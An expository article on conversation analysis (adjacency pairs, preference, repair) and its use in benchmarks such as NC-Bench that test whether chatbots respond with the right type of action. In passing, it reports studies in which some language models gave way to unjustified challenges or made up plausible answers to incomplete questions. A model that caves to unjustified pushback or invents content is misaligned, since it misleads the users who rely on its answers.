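# Sequence Organisation in Conversation and Its Use in Testing Dialogue Systems

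## Conversation analysis and dialogue systems in brief

Sequence organisation is the ordering of turns at talk into courses of action, such as a question and its answer, an offer and its refusal, or an exchange in which two people agree that a matter is finished. Sociologists have described it since the 1960s through conversation analysis (CA), the study of how people organise talk, using recordings of everyday interaction. Designers of dialogue systems, such as chatbots and voice assistants, have borrowed these descriptions, at first to write better dialogues and more recently to test language models.

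Such a test can pick up a chatbot repeating an explanation that the user has already acknowledged. In an example from *NC-Bench* (Moore, An and colleagues, 2026), a user asks what family resemblance means in Wittgenstein's philosophy. The chatbot answers in one sentence that overlapping similarities define a concept, which needs no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. The user writes "Got it." The chatbot then begins "In other words" and explains family resemblance again. *NC-Bench* also prints a version in which the chatbot replies to "Got it" with "Glad to help clarify!", and counts only that version as right.

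The second explanation is grammatical and on topic, and Moore and colleagues grant that its content is correct. But the user had claimed to understand, and the chatbot replied as if they had not. The fault cannot lie in the reply alone, because the same reply would have been appropriate if the user had written "What do you mean?" instead, and it would have passed under the scoring rules that Moore and colleagues use for requests to rephrase.

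### Recorded talk and the question "why that now?"

Harvey Sacks, Emanuel Schegloff and Gail Jefferson founded CA within sociology in the 1960s. Sacks had trained as a lawyer, and Schegloff tells a story in his *Introduction to Sacks Lectures on Conversation Volume 1* that suggests what drew Sacks away from the law. A group of students was arguing over whether a landowner could claim damages from a pilot who flew over the land in a proper manner, and they tested how low a "proper" flight could be. They seriously discussed 1,000 feet and 250 feet, but dismissed five feet as unreasonable. Sacks wanted to know why nobody had called the previous figure unreasonable. The legal reasoning they were learning evidently depended on common sense that shaped the argument but that the argument could not examine. Sacks went on to look for such unstated methods in talk. His early lectures, which began at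 the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1964, dealt with telephone calls to a suicide prevention centre.

Sacks insisted on recordings, which let another analyst replay the same few seconds and disagree. Linguists influenced by Noam Chomsky considered actual talk too defective a sample of linguistic competence to be worth studying, so they worked with sentences they made up. According to Heritage in *Conversation Analysis*, Sacks objected that an invented example can contain only what an audience will accept as reasonable, whereas close observation turns up things nobody would have thought to invent. For the same reason, conversation analysts have generally avoided role play and laboratory tasks and kept to naturally occurring talk, meaning talk that would have taken place whether or not a researcher was interested in it. Goodwin and Heritage (1990) concede in *Conversation Analysis*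 that the method is slow, since the analyst has to transcribe much more than the words.

One of Heritage's extracts shows why the extra detail is useful. A health visitor, a nurse who calls on families at home, is with the parents of a new baby, who is chewing on something. "He's enjoying that, isn't he," she remarks. Before she has finished, the father quietly agrees that he certainly is. The mother follows without any gap, her words broken up by little bursts of breath or laughter, and says that the baby isn't hungry, because he has just had his bottle. After half a second of silence, the health visitor turns to the brand of milk. The transcript marks all of this, with a bracket where two voices overlap, a symbol for lowered volume, an equals sign where one turn runs straight into another, and a figure in tenths of a second for the silence. A plain record of the words would lose the mother's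 haste and uneasy delivery, which are part of the evidence that she heard the remark differently from her husband. He took it as something to agree with, while she took it as a possible criticism of how she was feeding her child.

Neither hearing follows from the words. Both parents had to work out at once why the nurse was saying this to them at this point. In *Opening up Closings*, Schegloff and Sacks phrase the general question as "why that now". Participants face it at every turn, because an utterance's position helps to determine what kind of utterance it is. Schegloff and Sacks point out, for example, that no feature of sound, grammar or meaning makes a sentence an answer. "About seven" gives a time after "When does the film start?" and a number of people after "How many people have you told?", and by itself it is hard to recognise as an answer.

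Participants can also check whether they understand each other, since each turn shows how its speaker understood the one before. Heritage describes three steps: somebody speaks, the recipient's reply shows how they understood it, and the first speaker lets that understanding stand or corrects it. Both know that they share an understanding only after the third step. The Wittgenstein exchange fails at that step. The user asked a question, the chatbot explained, and the user said "Got it" to indicate that the explanation had worked. The chatbot's next turn gave the user no sign that it had registered this.

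### Turns, actions and norms

A turn is one speaker's stretch of talk before another speaker takes over. It need not match any unit of grammar. In *Sequencing in Conversational Openings*, Schegloff allows a turn to run from a single "mm" to a string of complex sentences, and one turn may do two jobs, as "Oh I'm fine. How are you" does. The standard account of how people allocate turns is *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn Taking for Conversation*, by Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson. Speakers build turns out of units (a sentence, a clause, a phrase, a word) whose end a listener can foresee. At each possible end, if the current speaker has selected someone to talk next, for example by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak. If not, anyone may start, and the first to start gets the turn. If nobody does, the current speaker may continue, and the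 same options apply at the next possible end. These rules make no mention of topic, setting or who the parties are. Sacks and colleagues intended this, because a system used by all kinds of people in all kinds of settings has to be general and adapt to each occasion only in how it is applied. This generality later made CA attractive to designers, who need patterns that work across subjects as different as banking and ordering pizza.

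In a typed chat, the send key mostly determines whose turn it is, but not what the turn should do. CA describes what a turn does as an action, such as asking, offering, refusing or thanking, which is distinct from the turn's words and subject matter. Schegloff (1999), in *Discourse, pragmatics, conversation, analysis*, argues that most talk makes better sense for what it is doing than for what it is about. In his example, two student couples are having dinner, and one diner tells another, with an obscenity, to hand him some butter. Nobody goes on to discuss butter. Two of the others ask for some too, and someone refuses, which is good evidence that the diners heard a request. Often the action is less clear. In Heritage's example, "Someone just vandalized my car" might be a complaint, an appeal for help or an excuse for arriving late. The listener has to decide which before answering, because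 a complaint calls for sympathy, an appeal for assistance and an excuse for forgiveness.

A sequence is a run of turns that together carry out a course of action, and it can break down even when the speakers stay on topic. Schegloff's *The Organization of Sequences as a Source of Coherence in Talk-in-Interaction* therefore treats the order that sequences give to talk as analytically distinct from topic. The chatbot in the opening exchange, for example, stayed on the subject of family resemblance throughout.

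The remaining term, norm, is the easiest to misread. In CA a norm is an expectation that participants hold each other to, so that they notice a departure and look for a reason behind it. Schegloff's study of telephone openings shows how this differs from a claim about frequency. He had recordings of roughly 500 calls made to or by the police, and in all but one of them the person who picked up the telephone spoke first. That rule held 99.8 per cent of the time, but Schegloff thought the exception had to be explained. In that call, someone lifted the receiver, a second passed in silence, and the caller, a policeman, said "Hello" before the other party announced "American Red Cross." Schegloff's solution was to treat the ringing telephone as a summons and the first word of whoever picks it up as the answer. On this account, the policeman's "Hello" repeats a summons that had gone unanswered.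 The same rule therefore covers all the calls, and it also covers calling someone's name across a room.

This counts as a norm because people object when it is broken. A student of Schegloff's who had been receiving obscene calls began lifting the receiver without speaking, so that she could hang up if she heard heavy breathing. Friends who rang her were irritated. This is a single anecdote, and Schegloff would not say how far his analysis held beyond his materials, but it shows that the friends noticed the missing "hello" and minded, which a count could not show. Goodwin and Heritage generalise the point to adjacency pairs, two-part exchanges such as question and answer in which the first part makes the second due. They write that the description of such a pair sets out a procedure by which people constrain one another and hold one another to account, rather than a statistical regularity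 or an internalised rule that drives behaviour.

A norm of this sort is also not advice on good manners. Schegloff noticed that even the obscene caller followed it, waiting for the student to say "hello" before uttering his obscenities. People can also use a norm to be rude. Schegloff and Sacks observe that saying "good-bye" without leaving room for the other person to say it back is a recognisable way of showing anger. This works only because both parties know that a reply was due.

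Under this definition, a chatbot does not necessarily break a norm by doing what people rarely do. Suppose someone counted a million conversations and found that people nearly always follow "Got it" with a brief acknowledgement or a change of subject. To decide whether a chatbot that goes on explaining has broken a norm, one would also want to know whether its users notice the departure and treat it as a lapse that calls for an explanation.

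### Systems that match and systems that generate

Moore and colleagues distinguish two kinds of dialogue system. The older kind, in which they include Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Watson, follows a structure its designers set in advance. The designers list "intents", the things a user might want, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card, and supply sample phrasings for each. A classifier assigns each utterance to the intent it most resembles, and the system returns the response for that intent, perhaps after asking for a missing detail such as which account. If no intent is close enough, the system apologises and asks the user to rephrase. Such a system can reply sensibly to "Got it" only if its designers anticipated that users would say it.

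A language model generates the next turn piece by piece as a likely continuation of the conversation so far, without a list of intents. It will produce something fluent after almost any input. This removes the most familiar annoyance of the older systems but allows a less obvious one, seen in the Wittgenstein exchange, where the reply is well formed but of the wrong kind. It also changes how a designer can use findings from CA. In an intent system, a pattern the designer writes into the dialogue will occur. With a language model, the designer can ask for the pattern in the instructions or train the model to produce it, but then has to check whether it occurs.

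### What the tests score

Most tests of language models would not catch the fault. They score what a model says, checking whether it is correct, helpful and faithful to any document the model received. Most tests that run over several turns do the same. Moore and colleagues single out MT-RAG, a benchmark for answering questions from retrieved passages, which rates the faithfulness, appropriateness, naturalness and completeness of the answers.

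A test of sequence scores the type of action a turn performs. Moore and colleagues built NC-Bench on patterns from IBM's Natural Conversation Framework, a design library adapted from conversation analysis. They give a model the start of a conversation, have it produce the next turn, and use a second language model to label what that turn does. After "Got it" or "thanks", they accept an acknowledgement, an assessment such as "great", a "you're welcome", a new topic, a check on whether there is anything else, or a blank reply, which counts as silence. A further answer fails, even if it is clear and accurate. A false answer to a question can pass, because the judge labels only the type of action. Moore and colleagues present their test as a complement to tests of content, and it could hardly replace them.

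Still, the type of action a response performs and its content cannot be kept entirely apart. *Pardon?* (2026), a study of models that take speech as input, masks the part of a spoken question on which the answer depends and tests whether the model asks about what it missed instead of answering. It argues that the usual practice of scoring answers to clean, complete questions encourages models to make up something plausible in such cases or fall back on a generic refusal. Here, asking the speaker to repeat the question is the right type of action, and it keeps the model from making up content.

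The case is less clear when a chatbot adds a sentence of explanation after "Got it". The sentence takes only a second or two to read, and some readers may be glad of it. The patterns come from conversations between people, who can take offence and demand an explanation, and it is not obvious that they apply to chatbots. Schegloff points out that people in classrooms, courts and news interviews adapt the practices of ordinary conversation to their own purposes. Broadcast interviewers, for instance, withhold the "oh" with which people ordinarily receive news, because the answer is meant for the audience. Talk with a machine might be another such form, with its own expectations.

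No single kind of evidence can settle whether human norms are fair targets for machines. Recorded talk can show what the norms are and how people enforce them on each other. Counts across languages help show whether a pattern belongs to conversation in general or to the English speakers whom the founders happened to record. Tests under controlled conditions show what the systems do, which varies a good deal. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) challenged the answers of five language models and found that some hardly budged when the challenge was justified, while others gave way when it was not. To learn whether users care, researchers can study transcripts of systems in actual use, where people object to a misplaced reply or let it pass, and run experiments that compare how users fare with and without the human pattern. More data may not resolve the conceptual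 dispute about whether one can hold a party to a norm if it has no stake in being held to it.

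## Adjacency pairs in recorded talk

The adjacency pair is the smallest sequence, and conversation analysts describe most longer sequences as expansions of it. Schegloff and Sacks give the pair five features. It consists of two utterances, which are adjacent and produced by different speakers. The utterances come in a fixed order, since some kinds (such as a question, an offer, or a request) open a pair as the first pair part, and others (such as an answer or a refusal) complete it as the second pair part. The first pair part also restricts what the second can be, so an offer calls for an acceptance or a refusal, and a greeting calls for another greeting.

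Schegloff and Sacks add a basic rule. Once someone has recognisably produced a first pair part, that speaker should stop at the first point where it might be complete, and another speaker should start there and produce a second pair part of the matching type. The rule depends on listeners recognising the first pair part. They can identify many questions by their grammar and most greetings by conventional words such as "hello", but they can still misinterpret a turn, and it may take several more turns to sort out the confusion.

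Schegloff and Sacks give two reasons why people use two utterances, rather than one, for something as simple as a farewell. The second utterance shows the first speaker whether the other person has understood and will go along. The pair also settles when the response should come. People allocate turns one at a time, so nothing guarantees that a particular remark will ever come up. Schegloff and Sacks mention some engineering students at Columbia University who met their dean to air complaints. Nobody complained, and a student who had been there told a reporter, "The conversation never got around to that." A first pair part avoids this problem by making the next turn the place for the wanted response.

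### Conditional relevance

Conditional relevance ties the two parts of an adjacency pair together. In *Commentary on Stivers and Rossano*, Schegloff (2010) reprints his 1968 definition along with the two problems he wanted it to solve. The first was how an analyst can treat two utterances as a pair when one might merely happen to follow the other. The second was how an analyst can call anything absent from a conversation when there is no end to the things nobody said at a given moment. His solution was that a first part makes a second expectable. If the second comes, people hear it as a response to the first. If it does not come, it is "officially absent", unlike the other things that nobody said.

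An officially absent answer changes what the caller may do next. In *On “Opening Sequencing”*, which introduces a text he wrote in 1970 and left unpublished until 2002, Schegloff returns to the summons. Once the other person has answered, the caller may not summon them again and has to say what the matter is. If no answer comes, the caller may repeat the summons, as the policeman ringing the Red Cross did. An answer also implies an earlier summons. Schegloff once saw a boy in a sandbox call out "What mommy" several times, climb out and run to his mother, who told him, "I didn't call." She had worked out from his answer that he thought he had heard a summons.

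A response that follows a first part must also fit it. In a recorded call to a radio talk show, one speaker builds up a point about employers who hire their relatives, and the other says "yeh" at each pause. The first speaker then asks "Why?", and the other says "Yeh" again and claims to understand. The first speaker objects, "Butchu didn' hear a word I said."

However, an answer can come late and still count. In Schegloff's example, one speaker asks, "Have you seen Jim?" The other asks, "Oh, is he in town?", learns that Jim got in yesterday, and only then answers, "No, I haven't." The question in between separates the two parts of the original pair, which by definition should be next to each other. But it only postpones the answer, which both speakers still treat as due.

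### Preference

Most first pair parts allow more than one kind of second pair part, and people treat the alternatives differently. After a request, conversation analysts call granting the preferred response and refusing the dispreferred one. These terms describe how people handle the two responses in talk, whatever they privately want. In *On the Organization of Sequences as a Source of "Coherence" in Talk-in-Interaction*, Schegloff imagines hosts who feel compelled to invite someone they would rather not see. The guest would rather stay away, but the way invitations and acceptances work can still bring them together.

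Both responses occur within a few seconds of each other in the telephone call that Schegloff analyses in that paper. A girl called Bonnie has just persuaded a boy called Jim to lend her a gun, and she asks him to bring it to a meeting. He quickly says "Sure", with no explanation. A little later he offers to bring his "good one", which she does not want. After a pause of a fifth of a second, she says a drawn-out "Oh no", begins a condition ("if you're"), drops it, and starts telling him what not to give her, which she also leaves unfinished. People usually give a preferred response at once and delay a dispreferred one with silences, hesitations and questions.

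Some refusals come without delay. In a dinner conversation printed in Stivers and Rossano's *Mobilising response in interaction* (2012), a husband offers his wife more milk, and she immediately declines with "Mm mm" and a small shake of the head. Presumably little is at stake in refusing milk. But delay precedes refusal often enough for people to expect a refusal from the delay alone. In a story that Schegloff and Sacks quote, a man telephoned some professors who were paying for his room and asked them to make a reservation for his parents as well. A "deep silence" followed, and he said that his parents would pay for their own, though nobody had refused.

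### One request in 125 lines of transcript

Bonnie and Jim, an on-again, off-again couple aged 14 or 15, were recorded on a call in 1974. Schegloff's transcript starts after they have discussed a meeting that both must attend. At lines 9 and 10 Bonnie says that she was wondering "if you'd let me borrow your gun", meaning a BB gun, an air gun that fires small pellets. Jim answers "Yeah, you can use it" at line 90. Schegloff treats the request and this answer as a single adjacency pair, and the rest of the talk as expansions of it.

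| Lines | What happens | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Bonnie asks for a favour and mentions an earlier call | Pre-expansion |
| 9–10 | Bonnie asks to borrow the gun | First pair part |
| 11–42 | They sort out which gun she means and twice misunderstand each other | Insert expansion, mainly about the request itself |
| 43–89 | Bonnie explains why she wants it, and Jim questions her | Insert expansion, about what Jim needs to know before answering |
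| 90 | Jim agrees | Second pair part |
| 91–125 | They settle which gun it will be and how she will get it | Post-expansion |

Schegloff points out in his textbook, *Sequence Organization in Interaction* (2007), that pre-expansions and insert expansions are themselves made of adjacency pairs. The person who is going to make the request can begin a pre-expansion. After the request, the other person, who now owes a response, can begin an insert expansion.

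Bonnie opens with "Wouldju do me a favor?" This is a first pair part, because Jim has to reply to it, but it also lets him know that a request is coming. People use such preliminaries to find out whether a request would succeed before they make it. Jim could have told her to go ahead, headed her off, or guessed what she wanted and offered it, perhaps a ride to the meeting, so that she never had to ask. He says that it depends on the favour and then "go ahead". This gives her permission to ask but warns her that he may refuse, which is the risk her question was designed to test.

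Before asking for the favour, Bonnie asks Jim whether his mother told him that she had called the other day. Schegloff had noticed elsewhere that people who say "Can I ask you a question?" generally say something else before the question itself, and he thinks Bonnie's opening makes room for a preliminary in the same way. The delay helps her because Jim, having already heard that she wants a favour, can infer that the earlier call was about it too without her saying so. He also learns that this is her second call about it, so he knows the request is not a small one.

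Jim delays answering the request. After 1.2 seconds he asks, "My gun?" Bonnie says "Yeah", and another second passes. She could have used either opening to scale the request down, but did not. Then Jim says, "What gun."

Jim meant to ask which gun. "Your gun" implies that he has only one, and he needs to know which one Bonnie means before he can decide whether to lend it. Schegloff calls this kind of insert expansion "post-first", because it deals with trouble in the first pair part. But "What gun" is also an idiomatic way of denying that one has a gun, and directly after a delicate request it works as a refusal. Bonnie hears it that way and challenges it with "Donchuh have a beebee gun?" The two are briefly at different points in the sequence, because Jim thinks he still owes an answer and Bonnie thinks he has given one. For her, the challenge is already a post-expansion. Jim then tells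 her that he has a lot of guns and meant "which gun".

Bonnie says "Oh" and, after some hesitation, asks if he has a really long one. This answers his question, but it is also a question, and Jim seems to take it only as an answer. He repeats "A really long one", and shortly afterwards asks, "Why would you like a really long one." This begins what Schegloff calls a "pre-second" expansion, in which the person who owes a response first gathers what he needs to give it. Bonnie, however, is still waiting for a yes or a no. After hearing her own phrase repeated, several silences and now another question, she concludes, "You don't have a really long one." Jim is baffled ("What?"). He does have one, and he tells her he only wants to know why she wants a gun. She replies with three "oh"s, the last of them loud.

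Schegloff sets the two misunderstandings side by side in an appendix and finds nearly the same steps in both, with silences at corresponding points. He had been sceptical of other researchers' claims to have found such parallels, but he says it may be time to reassess them.

Insert expansions of this length also occur when adults discuss everyday matters. In one of Stivers and Rossano's recordings, a woman asks her husband whether he can get baseball tickets for a visiting friend. He asks when the friend needs them, and more than thirty lines of transcript pass before he says that he can ask someone.

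Jim jokingly answers his own question ("You're gonna shoot your mom"), and then Bonnie gives the real answer, which is that she is doing a pantomime in her drama class to a song from a record of *Annie Get Your Gun*. Jim interrupts to ask whether she will be on stage in front of the whole school, and then whether it happens at lunch. After dealing with these questions, she resumes her explanation in the words she used before the interruption and ends by saying that Annie has a gun. Schegloff thinks speakers often repeat a word from the question in this way to show that a long answer is finishing. Jim ignores the hint. He asks whether she is playing Annie, whether she is a good actress and, when she says no, how she came to be Annie in that case. She is explaining that everyone in the class has to do a different pantomime when he says, "Yeah, you can use it."

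### Why the topic can change while the sequence holds

Jim's agreement to lend the gun is unrelated to the topic he and Bonnie have been discussing, which is acting. The last gun anyone mentioned was Annie's, not the one he is lending. His verb is also new, since Bonnie had asked to "borrow" the gun and they had then talked about having one and wanting one. Yet Bonnie has little difficulty understanding him. After 0.4 seconds she asks, "Can?" Someone who didn't know what he was talking about would more likely have said "Huh?" or "What?" Her question checks only whether he said yes or no, so she must already have worked out what he was responding to. She could do this because her request was still open, and she had been waiting for the answer throughout the talk about drama class.

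A sequence can also break down while the topic stays the same. Later in the call, Jim asks Bonnie why she would like a really long one, and she says that he doesn't have a really long one. Her remark is on topic but makes no sense to him as a reply, because he does not know that she is still waiting for an answer to a question. Since a sequence can also hold together when the topic changes, Schegloff argues for keeping the two separate in analysis, though he allows that they go together in much ordinary talk.

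He says only that some old issues come up again after the grant, but that part of the talk deserves a closer look. Jim has agreed to lend a gun, but he and Bonnie haven't settled which gun or how she will get it. Bonnie asks him to bring it to the meeting, then specifies the longest one he has, which reopens the question of which gun. Jim proposes the good one instead. She refuses, and he suggests that she come over, because the good one shoots well but "doesn't look all that good". She needs it for a pantomime, so looks matter. Jim says he has two guns and she can pick one, though he had earlier mentioned a "lotta guns". After several silences, Bonnie says all right, but she will have to bring a friend.

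Each of these exchanges is a small pair, and most of them make sense only as ways of carrying out what Jim granted at line 90. The invitation is harder to classify, because a visit is more than a loan, especially between these two, and one could argue that Jim has started a new sequence. However, he gives the gun as the reason for the visit, and Bonnie accepts it on those terms. Post-expansions can also be very short, like the user's two-word "Got it" in the exchange about Wittgenstein.

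### How analysts defend a reading

Schegloff and Sacks argue that the order in a conversation exists primarily for the people who produce it. This is a general answer to anyone who suspects that Schegloff has imposed a tidy structure on two teenagers rambling.

Each turn shows how its speaker understood the one before, so analysts look first to the next turn for evidence. Schegloff's evidence that "What gun." can sound like a refusal is Bonnie's next turn, which disputes a refusal. His evidence that Jim meant something else is that Jim says so after seeing how she took it. A reader who stopped at "What gun." would have little evidence for choosing between the two readings. The judge in NC-Bench is in much the same position, because it labels the model's turn before any user has replied.

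Absent responses provide a second kind of evidence. When nobody in a room is talking, everyone is silent, yet people will describe one particular person as silent. Schegloff and Sacks point out that this makes sense only if it was that person's turn to speak. In the same way, the man with the hotel rooms treated the silence after his request as the professors' silence. Such evidence allows an analyst to say that a response was missing, and not just that none occurred.

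Analysts also look for cases that seem to break the proposed rule. Schegloff holds, for example, that somebody who summons another person and gets an answer is obliged to say something more. People who change their mind after calling out are only apparent exceptions, because they say "Oh, never mind" instead of falling silent. By cancelling what they were going to say, they show that they were obliged to go on. Similarly, people who ring a shop to find out whether it is open often know the answer as soon as someone picks up, but many ask anyway. A true exception would force the analyst to revise the rule, as the silent Red Cross call did with the rule about who speaks first on the telephone.

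All of this depends on good records. Schegloff abandoned a plan to turn his dissertation into a book in 1970, partly because it used newspaper clippings and scenes he had seen once and written down, and he no longer thought such material could support his claims. The boy in the sandbox is one of those scenes, so it illustrates the backward tie between answer and summons more than it proves that tie. He would hardly have remembered the second of silence in the Red Cross call if he had heard the call only once.

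### What a single case cannot show

A close reading of one call cannot show how often anything happens. When Schegloff writes that speakers "regularly" or "generally" do something, he is summarising his experience of many recordings, and he gives no figures here. He also chose this call because it suited the points he wanted to make. The call shows that a sequence can survive a long change of topic. We would need to count cases across many calls to learn whether sequences usually do so, or how many requests end in agreement after eighty lines of questions.

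The analysis also does not show whether the conversation went well. Bonnie got the gun, but she twice wrongly inferred that Jim was turning her down, and he made her explain herself at some length before he agreed. They may both have enjoyed it, and the transcript records laughter, but a structural analysis does not measure satisfaction. It mostly leaves out motives too, so it cannot show whether Jim's invitation at the end was really about guns.

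There is even some doubt about where the sequence begins. Before asking for the favour, Bonnie had asked whether Jim was going to the meeting. Bruce Dorval, who edited the volume containing the paper, suggested to Schegloff that this might have been a first, abandoned approach to the request. Schegloff replied that, if so, the sequence began earlier and his analysis would stand. That seems right for the request for the gun, but the analyst evidently has some discretion about where to start.

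### Do pairs overstate the pressure to respond?

Tanya Stivers and Federico Rossano, who work in the field, have made the most searching criticism of the adjacency pair. They accept that offers, requests and questions make a response due. In an English study that they cite, 85 per cent of responses to questions were answers. People who get no answer may complain ("I asked you a question"), and people who cannot answer usually give a reason, such as not knowing. But some other opening turns seem not to make a response due. In one of Stivers and Rossano's recordings, Lance is shaping hamburgers in a shared kitchen while his housemate Gio sits beside him, looking at the burgers. "This is gonna be good," says Lance. "These smell good." Gio says nothing for 0.8 seconds and then asks which burgers are for their housemate Judy. Lance answers at once, and neither treats the missing reply to his remark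 as a lapse.

Analysts had classed evaluative remarks like these, which they call assessments, as first pair parts. If conditional relevance were simply present or absent, Gio's silence should have been noticeable. Stivers and Rossano propose that conditional relevance comes in degrees. A request puts more pressure on the listener to respond than an assessment does, and a speaker can add to the pressure by using the grammar of a question, using rising intonation, looking at the listener, or choosing a subject that the listener knows more about. Lance did none of these. He was looking at the meat and making plain statements, and Gio knew as much about the burgers as he did.

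Stivers and Rossano's best evidence comes from speakers who try again after getting no response. A newly married woman, Kim, tells her husband, "I put raisins in the salad," looking straight ahead. He does not respond, so she turns to him and asks, "D'you like that?", now using all four means at once. He replies "Mm hm" and, after a pause, "Love raisins." Speakers who turn to these features after a first attempt fails evidently expect them to work. Stivers and Rossano also suggest that Kim did not begin this way because praise means more when nobody has had to ask for it.

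Schegloff was not persuaded. He thought that several of the remarks in their examples did not begin sequences, and that they had misread others. The husband, he observed, says that he loves raisins and avoids saying that he likes them in the salad. Schegloff also objected to the idea of one person putting pressure on another, since conditional relevance is a relation between utterances. A summons calls for an answer without any of the four features. He also asked what would count as evidence of "pressure" in a single case, since response rates for a whole collection cannot simply be applied to each exchange within it.

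This last objection has some force. Stivers and Rossano examined 336 requests for information in English and Italian and found that 70 per cent had the grammar of a question and that in 61 per cent the speaker looked at the listener. These features are therefore common in requests, but the chapter does not compare requests to see whether those with more of the features get more replies.

Schegloff's own explanation is the setting. In 1973 he and Sacks had already treated people who share a living room, an office or a car as a separate case. Such people are in a "continuing state of incipient talk", in which conversation can lapse and start again without anyone having ended it. In a kitchen, then, a silence after a remark may be only a lapse. EMCA Wiki's *Mobilizing response*, an entry in a reference work for conversation analysts, summarises a related point by the linguist Elizabeth Couper-Kuhlen.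 In her view, conditional relevance does not hold in gatherings where people are not focused on talking to one another, and a speaker like Kim who tries again may be trying to turn such a gathering into a conversation.

In their reply, *A Scalar View of Response Relevance*, Stivers and Rossano (2010) ask how people would know which set of rules applies, given that the two kinds of occasion blend into each other. They also find it strange to treat a shared meal as the special case, when most of the world's talk is of that sort and many languages have never been spoken on a telephone. They suspect that people respond more on the telephone because a silent listener may no longer be there, which they say researchers could test. In place of an on-off rule, they propose a dimmer switch, which lets a speaker put full pressure on the listener to respond but doesn't require it.

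The dispute has little bearing on Bonnie and Jim's exchange, since both sides agree that a request makes a response due, and the two were talking by telephone. It matters more for anyone who wants to turn adjacency pairs into rules. A rule requiring a reply to every remark that could open a sequence would count Gio's silence as a mistake, though neither he nor Lance treated it as one.

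## Repair and closing in recorded talk

Jim started a repair when he said "What gun." to find out which gun Bonnie meant. Repair is the set of practices people use to deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. The talk that causes the trouble, here Bonnie's "your gun", is called the trouble source. *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, 1977) describes how repair works, and most later studies build on it.

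They avoided the word "correction" because much repair involves no mistake. Someone who says "Mary uh", wonders aloud what the surname was and arrives at "Thompson" has not replaced anything. Another speaker begins to say that the bell rang, stops, and says "the doorbell rang", although "bell" would have done. Real mistakes may also pass without comment. An Avon saleswoman says "which is the newest fragrances", and neither she nor the customer does anything about it. An analyst therefore has to find repairs by looking for places where the participants treat something as trouble, rather than by looking for errors. Sacks and Schegloff had already written that "All talk is repairable" in an unpublished manuscript of about 1971.

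### Who starts a repair and who completes it

Schegloff and colleagues distinguish starting a repair from completing it. The speaker of the trouble source or someone else may do each, which gives four combinations. A speaker who says "this year I mean this quarter" does both. In another recording, Dan says that Al is here today. Two seconds later Roger asks "He is?", and Dan changes this to "Well he was." Roger started the repair and Dan completed it. The reverse happens when a speaker says they have forgotten Mr Watts's first name and the listener supplies "Dan Watts". A listener may also do both, as when one speaker says that a group in the gym were just playing around and the other puts in "fooling around".

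A repair can also fail. Roger asks what the others think, Ken says "Hm?", and Roger says "Forget it."

The chances to start a repair come in a fixed order. The speaker has the first chance during the turn, and usually takes it by cutting off a word, stretching a sound or saying "uh". The speaker has another in the brief gap after the turn could be complete. For example, one speaker says "He's stage manager" and, after two seconds of silence, adds that he is actually first assistant. The listener can start a repair in the next turn. If the listener doesn't, the speaker can still do so in the turn after that. Hannah says that a man is going to make his own paintings, Bea says "Mm hm", and Hannah adds "or I mean his own frames." Nearly all repairs start within these three turns.

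Listeners generally let a speaker finish before responding to a mistake, even when they could easily speak sooner. In one example, three children are playing water tag, and Steven, counting to ten, goes from six to eleven and then eight. Susan lets him finish before she says "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" He repeats the faulty count, Nancy says "Eleven?", and he gets it right. "That's better," says Susan. Both girls presumably knew that seven comes after six, and either could have corrected him immediately.

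Schegloff and colleagues conclude that listeners hold back to let speakers fix their own talk. The rules of turn-taking do not fully explain the delay, because people often begin an ordinary reply slightly early, overlapping the end of the previous turn, but rarely start a repair that way and tend to leave a gap first. *Other-initiated repair across languages* (Dingemanse and Enfield, 2015) reports English measurements in which listeners most often started a repair after about 0.8 seconds, while answers to yes/no questions took 0.3 seconds on average. The same study found that listeners also use the gap to work out belatedly what they heard, or to show puzzlement with their faces, so the silence is not only for the speaker's benefit.

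### Why speakers mostly correct themselves

The order of opportunities explains much of the imbalance towards self-correction. By the time a listener can start a repair, the speaker has had two chances to do so and has usually taken one if anything needed fixing. Listeners add to the imbalance by mostly using their turn just to point out the trouble. Ken mentions somebody who likes "that waider over there". Al says "Wait-er?", Ken says "Waitress, sorry", and Al says "That's better." Al evidently knew the right word but left Ken to say it. Repairs that listeners start therefore tend to end in self-correction too, though they take two extra turns. Schegloff and colleagues call this pattern a preference for self-correction. As with requests, "preference" does not refer to anyone's wishes.

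Schegloff and colleagues also point out that a listener who understands a turn well enough to correct it can reply to it, and normally does. Correcting it instead delays the reply, which speakers often take as disagreement, so correctors have a reason to hedge. When Lori says that single beds are "awfully thin" to sleep on, for example, Ellen asks, "You mean narrow?" Blunt corrections mostly come after a guess that invited one. Bill, hearing some birds, says "Quail, I think", and Ben eventually tells him that it is a pigeon. Schegloff and colleagues thought that parents might correct children more freely, because children are still learning to monitor their own talk, but had examined only a little talk between parents and children.

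Their paper describes self-correction as "vastly more common" than correction by others but gives no counts. Kendrick (2015), in *Other-initiated repair in English*, later collected 227 repairs that listeners had started in informal British and American conversations. Only 13, under 6 per cent, were outright corrections. This supports the claim that listeners rarely correct speakers outright, but it does not test the claim that speakers start most repairs themselves, because the collection excludes repairs that speakers started.

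### How listeners start a repair

A listener can point to the trouble vaguely or precisely, and the choice affects what the speaker has to do next. Dingemanse and Enfield therefore describe each form by how narrowly it locates the trouble and what kind of answer it calls for. The forms in the table run roughly from the vaguest to the most precise.

| Form | Examples | What the speaker should do next |
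|---|---|---|
| Open | "Huh?", "What?", "Sorry?" | Repeat the turn, perhaps more clearly |
| Question word | "Who?", "Where?" | Repeat or specify one item |
| Question word with part of the turn | "All the what?", "Which wall." | Supply or specify the item in that slot |
| Partial repeat | "One ten?" | Confirm, correct or explain the item |
| Candidate understanding | "In France?" | Confirm or correct the listener's version |

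In one of Kendrick's recordings, Jessica asks, "Josh, were you drunk last night?" He says "What?", she asks again in nearly the same words, and he says "Yeah." Josh's "What?" didn't show which part of the question was the problem, so she repeated all of it. Sometimes speakers also make a turn clearer when they repeat it. When James remarks that it "was much easier with him" and Kerry says "What", he repeats the remark and adds "in here".

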